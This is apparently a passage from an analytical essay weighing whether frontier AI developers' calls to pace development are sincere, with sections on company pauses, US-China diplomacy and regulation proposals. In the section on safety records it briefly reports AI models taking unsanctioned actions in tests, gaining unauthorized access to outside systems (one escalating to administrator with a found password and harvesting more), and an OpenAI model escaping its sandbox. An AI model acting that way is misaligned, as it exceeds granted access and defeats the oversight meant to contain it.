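Amodei calls this influence the "Race to the Top." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives the example of recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He adds that similar effects sometimes come through customers and the press. The September appeal led to another example when Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's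 commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." This admission goes against his interest, so it deserves more weight than his remarks about recruitment, which flatter Anthropic.

He could still defend a narrower premise. Rivals can easily copy a practice that attracts good staff, whereas a company that paused for a long time might lose its position without being imitated. Rivals might also hire its idle researchers. But if a leader speeds up its rivals by racing, it would be strange if slowing down had no effect on them, which contradicts the strict form of the premise. How much effect a pause would have is still unknown.

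### Whether the careful company makes things safer

Amodei says that Anthropic was founded on the idea that AI would be less dangerous with the company than without it. Mowshowitz disputes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and so draws the other companies into both races. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate, which would mean that the race to the top does not justify the race to superintelligence. He also notes Amodei's concession, in a footnote, that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

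The dispute is over whether a careful entrant's better record outweighs the extra corner-cutting that its presence causes, and neither side has the figures. The UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. That is uncomfortable for a company that claims to be the careful one, but we can't use the count to rank the companies without knowing how many runs used each model or how hard each was pushed. Anthropic has also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, though OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face was larger. In one of the Anthropic cases, a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then collected more passwords and changed system settings.

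In November METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the gain came from AI doing AI research. A company that accelerates the technology this much may still be making it safer than a less careful rival would, but its safety advantage must be larger to outweigh the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it does. The premise is undetermined, and the companies are better able than their critics to resolve it.

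### Whether an agreement is available

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have talked about AI all year without discussing a slowdown in any detail. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents and to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

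The incident channel is modest but would still be difficult to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

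When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the countries should coordinate to keep AI "always under human control", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA 'sob controle humano'*, which took the remark from Chinese state media. Trump agreed that people needed to be careful with AI but said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it and would not allow such regulation. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on minimum safety guardrails, but the other accounts of the meeting don't mention this, so relying on it would be unwise. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing friction over American restrictions on advanced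 AI chips and reports that the leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

A developer that blames China for the lack of an agreement has to explain this exchange, in which Xi asked for coordination and Trump refused international rules. Xi's request doesn't show that he would accept limits on Chinese laboratories. China's foreign ministry calls its AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but a government could say all this while its companies raced ahead. Trump's refusal doesn't show that an agreement is impossible either, since presidents change their minds and AI companies can try to persuade them.

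China rejected Amodei's September appeal. Alberto reports that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook," and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI through technological barriers. Amodei had combined the proposed slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and had said that it must not let Beijing overtake the United States. A Chinese official could dislike that package and still accept a slowdown that treated both countries alike, but nobody seems to have offered one.

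Agreement among the American companies faces different obstacles. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators but doesn't solve the legal problem. The premise that no workable agreement exists has been neither established nor refuted. No treaty was on offer in 2026, but that does not amount to a series of refusals.

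### What the pauses show

The companies' own decisions also provided something like an experiment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off system in which developers test a model. OpenAI paused training again in September and later shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

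Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely it behaves as its developers intend. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue.

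These pauses count against the claim that no company can slow down on its own. The experts cited earlier by Fortune said that none could do so credibly, but at least two did so for a few weeks, and neither collapsed. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus in late October that pretraining had slipped by more than a month, and on 19 November it still raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut on record.

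We can learn very little about long pauses from short ones. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are a few months away. If the company's lead were three months, six weeks would use up about half of it. The same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over a Chinese rival. In either case the company would still be ahead when it resumed. A pause of a year would put it behind everyone, unless they paused too or had been relying on its work, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows what a company in that position would suffer. The harm from a pause need not increase smoothly with its length.

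Some of the pauses may not have been sacrifices. A company that has lost control of its agents has good commercial reasons to fix its security before doing anything else, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui reports that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT subscription because Astra used so much of it. One X user accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the delay as "heroic moral restraint." We can't rule out that accusation from the dates, but the prospectus had already described the delay as a security measure a month before Amodei's essay, and Amodei says that no particular incident caused the delay.

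Holding back a finished model is weaker evidence than delaying its training. The developer can still use the model, and if it uses its best models to build better ones, it might lose very little progress by keeping them to itself. Musk suggested something close to this when he said that companies could withhold new capabilities while research continued. To try to address this problem, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the next one, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

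### How the developers did on the conduct tests

The table applies the six tests to the two companies with the fullest records. A grade of "Supported" means that a company's behavior fits what a sincere believer in the race claim would do.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down when pressure eases | Undetermined, since the pressure has not eased | Undetermined, for the same reason |
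| Supports rules that would bind its rivals and itself | Supported | Undetermined |
| Makes a conditional offer to stop that others can verify | Undetermined: it accepts inspectors but has set no terms for stopping | Undetermined: Altman raised a joint pause with staff, without published terms |
| Tells every audience the same thing | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accepts the argument from a rival | Supported for American rivals, undetermined for Chinese ones | Undetermined |
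| Says in advance what would change its mind | Contradicted in February, with a new chance in January | Undetermined |

Nobody can yet run the first test properly, because no leading company has been far enough ahead to relax. Anthropic did postpone a model while its rivals were close, which is more than the test requires and seemingly more than its own rules require. Under the policy it adopted in February, a decision to pause depends partly on whether the company has a lead over its competitors, and by Amodei's account that lead is thin. Either he accepted a risk that the policy would have let him avoid, or a six-week delay was too short for the policy's reasoning to apply. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far, on 9 November. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for its research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Anthropic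 later put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic does best on the test about binding rules. Amodei wants Congress to require independent audits, and risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or use them internally, and to let the government block dangerous models. He also wants embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help to build its successor. That wait is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. Someone who believes the race claim would propose this, doing a little alone and asking for laws that require the rest.

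The wait would set Anthropic back somewhat against foreign rivals, since American law wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories. If the United States leads China by six to 12 months, a wait that delayed each new generation of models by its full length could use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The real loss would be smaller because other research could continue, but it would recur with each generation. Amodei says that the United States has room for reasonable precautions.

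He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. A company hoping to hide behind regulation would probably want the opposite on both points. He took a similar position in 2025, when he publicly opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI without passing a federal law to replace their rules. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, in September 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

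OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose a starting point for shared safety standards. But Brockman was an original backer of Leading the Future, a political fund set up in 2025 that campaigns against state AI laws and for a single national framework. Opposing state laws is consistent with wanting either a strict national standard or weak rules, so we would have to see which national bill OpenAI was prepared to support. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* finds more detail and more explicit limits in Amodei's proposal than in those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

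Joining the voluntary accord is poor evidence of a company's intentions, because a company that never meant to slow down would lose nothing by signing. The same is true of endorsing the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked only for the ability to slow down. Letting evaluators in is better evidence, because they might find something embarrassing. However, Mowshowitz says this commitment hasn't been entirely met in practice. He writes that the laboratories are doing good things by admitting evaluators but aren't showing them everything an employee would see, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

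The conditional offer test is the most revealing, although neither company has clearly passed or failed it. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first is about rivals, so Anthropic might still want to continue for the other two even if China and every other competitor agreed to stop. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects that he would not.

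If Mowshowitz is right, the race claim isn't Amodei's whole reason for building AI, and perhaps not his main one. This doesn't make him insincere, because he states the other reasons openly. But refuting the race claim would not refute his case for building AI, and he could not rely on that claim alone to excuse risks he would be willing to take anyway. OpenAI is in a similar position. Altman and Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI," and that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. People who value competition for those reasons may see rivals as a benefit as well as a threat.

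On the test about audiences, critics can point out that Anthropic's prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. Yet eleven days after the shares went on sale, the company announced that it had put new frontier releases on hold. The statements aren't strictly incompatible, since a company can consider releases essential and still suspend them for safety. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay to pretraining. But a shareholder might still have wanted to know about the hold on releases, and critics could fairly ask when the company made that decision.

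Anthropic mostly extends its own reasoning to its American rivals. Amodei did not treat the Hugging Face attack as proof that OpenAI was uniquely reckless, and said that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he mentions less severe incidents at Anthropic. He doesn't extend the reasoning to China. A Chinese developer could say that it must not let the United States build AI first, and Amodei would reject this because of the kind of government China has. That difference is real and anyone can see it, but it bears on who should control the technology, not on whether a Chinese laboratory would build it more dangerously.

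Anthropic failed the last test in February, when it replaced an advance commitment before the situation it feared had arisen. Its defenders can say that it gave its reasons, and that Amodei has since explained what changed his mind about slowing down. He thought it made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now cites AI's growing role in building AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. In November he promised to extend the delay if security and alignment aren't good enough in January, but he didn't say how good they would have to be. Outsiders will see whether the training starts, but they won't know whether the company kept to its condition unless the embedded evaluators report on it. He also promised more broadly that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but he gave no date and didn't list the findings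 that would persuade him.

Zuckerberg doesn't belong in the table. He said the industry didn't need to slow down, not that he would slow down if the others did. He saw nothing to excuse, so a test of whether his excuse is sincere doesn't apply to him.

### Competing explanations

Critics explain the calls for a slowdown in several ways, some of which are incompatible. The most common explanation is that they are a sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for pacing the race, Anthropic was winning it, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf doesn't think this makes Amodei's warnings false. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, and concludes that the government should set the pace instead of the companies. The X user who complained about the six-week delay thought instead that Anthropic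 had fallen behind and that it wanted the law to make its competitors wait while it caught up.

Each of these stories is plausible by itself, but together they make self-interest an explanation for a slowdown request whatever Anthropic's position. If Anthropic is ahead, a slowdown protects its lead, and if it is behind, a slowdown lets it catch up. A critic who would have suspected the company in either case learns nothing about its motives from the request. To learn something, the critic needs a feature of the proposal that a selfish company would want and a sincere one would not.

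The most promising candidate is the burden on smaller rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that only companies with large legal teams can afford such rules, and that the incumbents would write them and "close the club" behind them. He also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses controlling the regulator. Amodei directs his proposals at companies with models at or near the frontier, which weakens the first objection, but a firm trying to reach the frontier would face the rules just as it began to compete. Mowshowitz worries instead that a large company could satisfy such rules on paper without becoming any safer.

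Others think the proposals are much too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. People who hold this view sometimes treat Amodei's refusal to support a ban as a sign of bad faith, but someone who believes AI can be built safely would also oppose a ban. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that if Amodei really thought AI could end humanity, he would have no business running Anthropic. This assumes that resigning would make the world safer, which depends on whether the presence of a careful company helps, and the record doesn't settle that question.

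The charge that people use the race claim to avoid regulation now fits some of them better than others. Trump has cited the need to win as a reason to reject a slowdown, and told the Shenzhen meeting that global rules would "suffocate" the technology. Amodei cites China as a reason not to pause, but he still asks for binding rules, and he supports tighter chip controls so that the United States can adopt them without falling behind. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for a regulator with the power to halt its training.

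Developers say that people who believed the race claim would behave this way. Anthropic says it has tried to put caution before speed and has advocated regulation even when accused of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. The laws it asks for, its opposition to federal preemption and the delay it imposed on itself all fit that account. They also fit a company that benefits from a reputation for caution, and Amodei openly says this reputation helps Anthropic recruit. Even a sincere warning about AI can advertise it. Amodei's second essay had a commercial effect when he mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude had helped it write faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during that day's trading.
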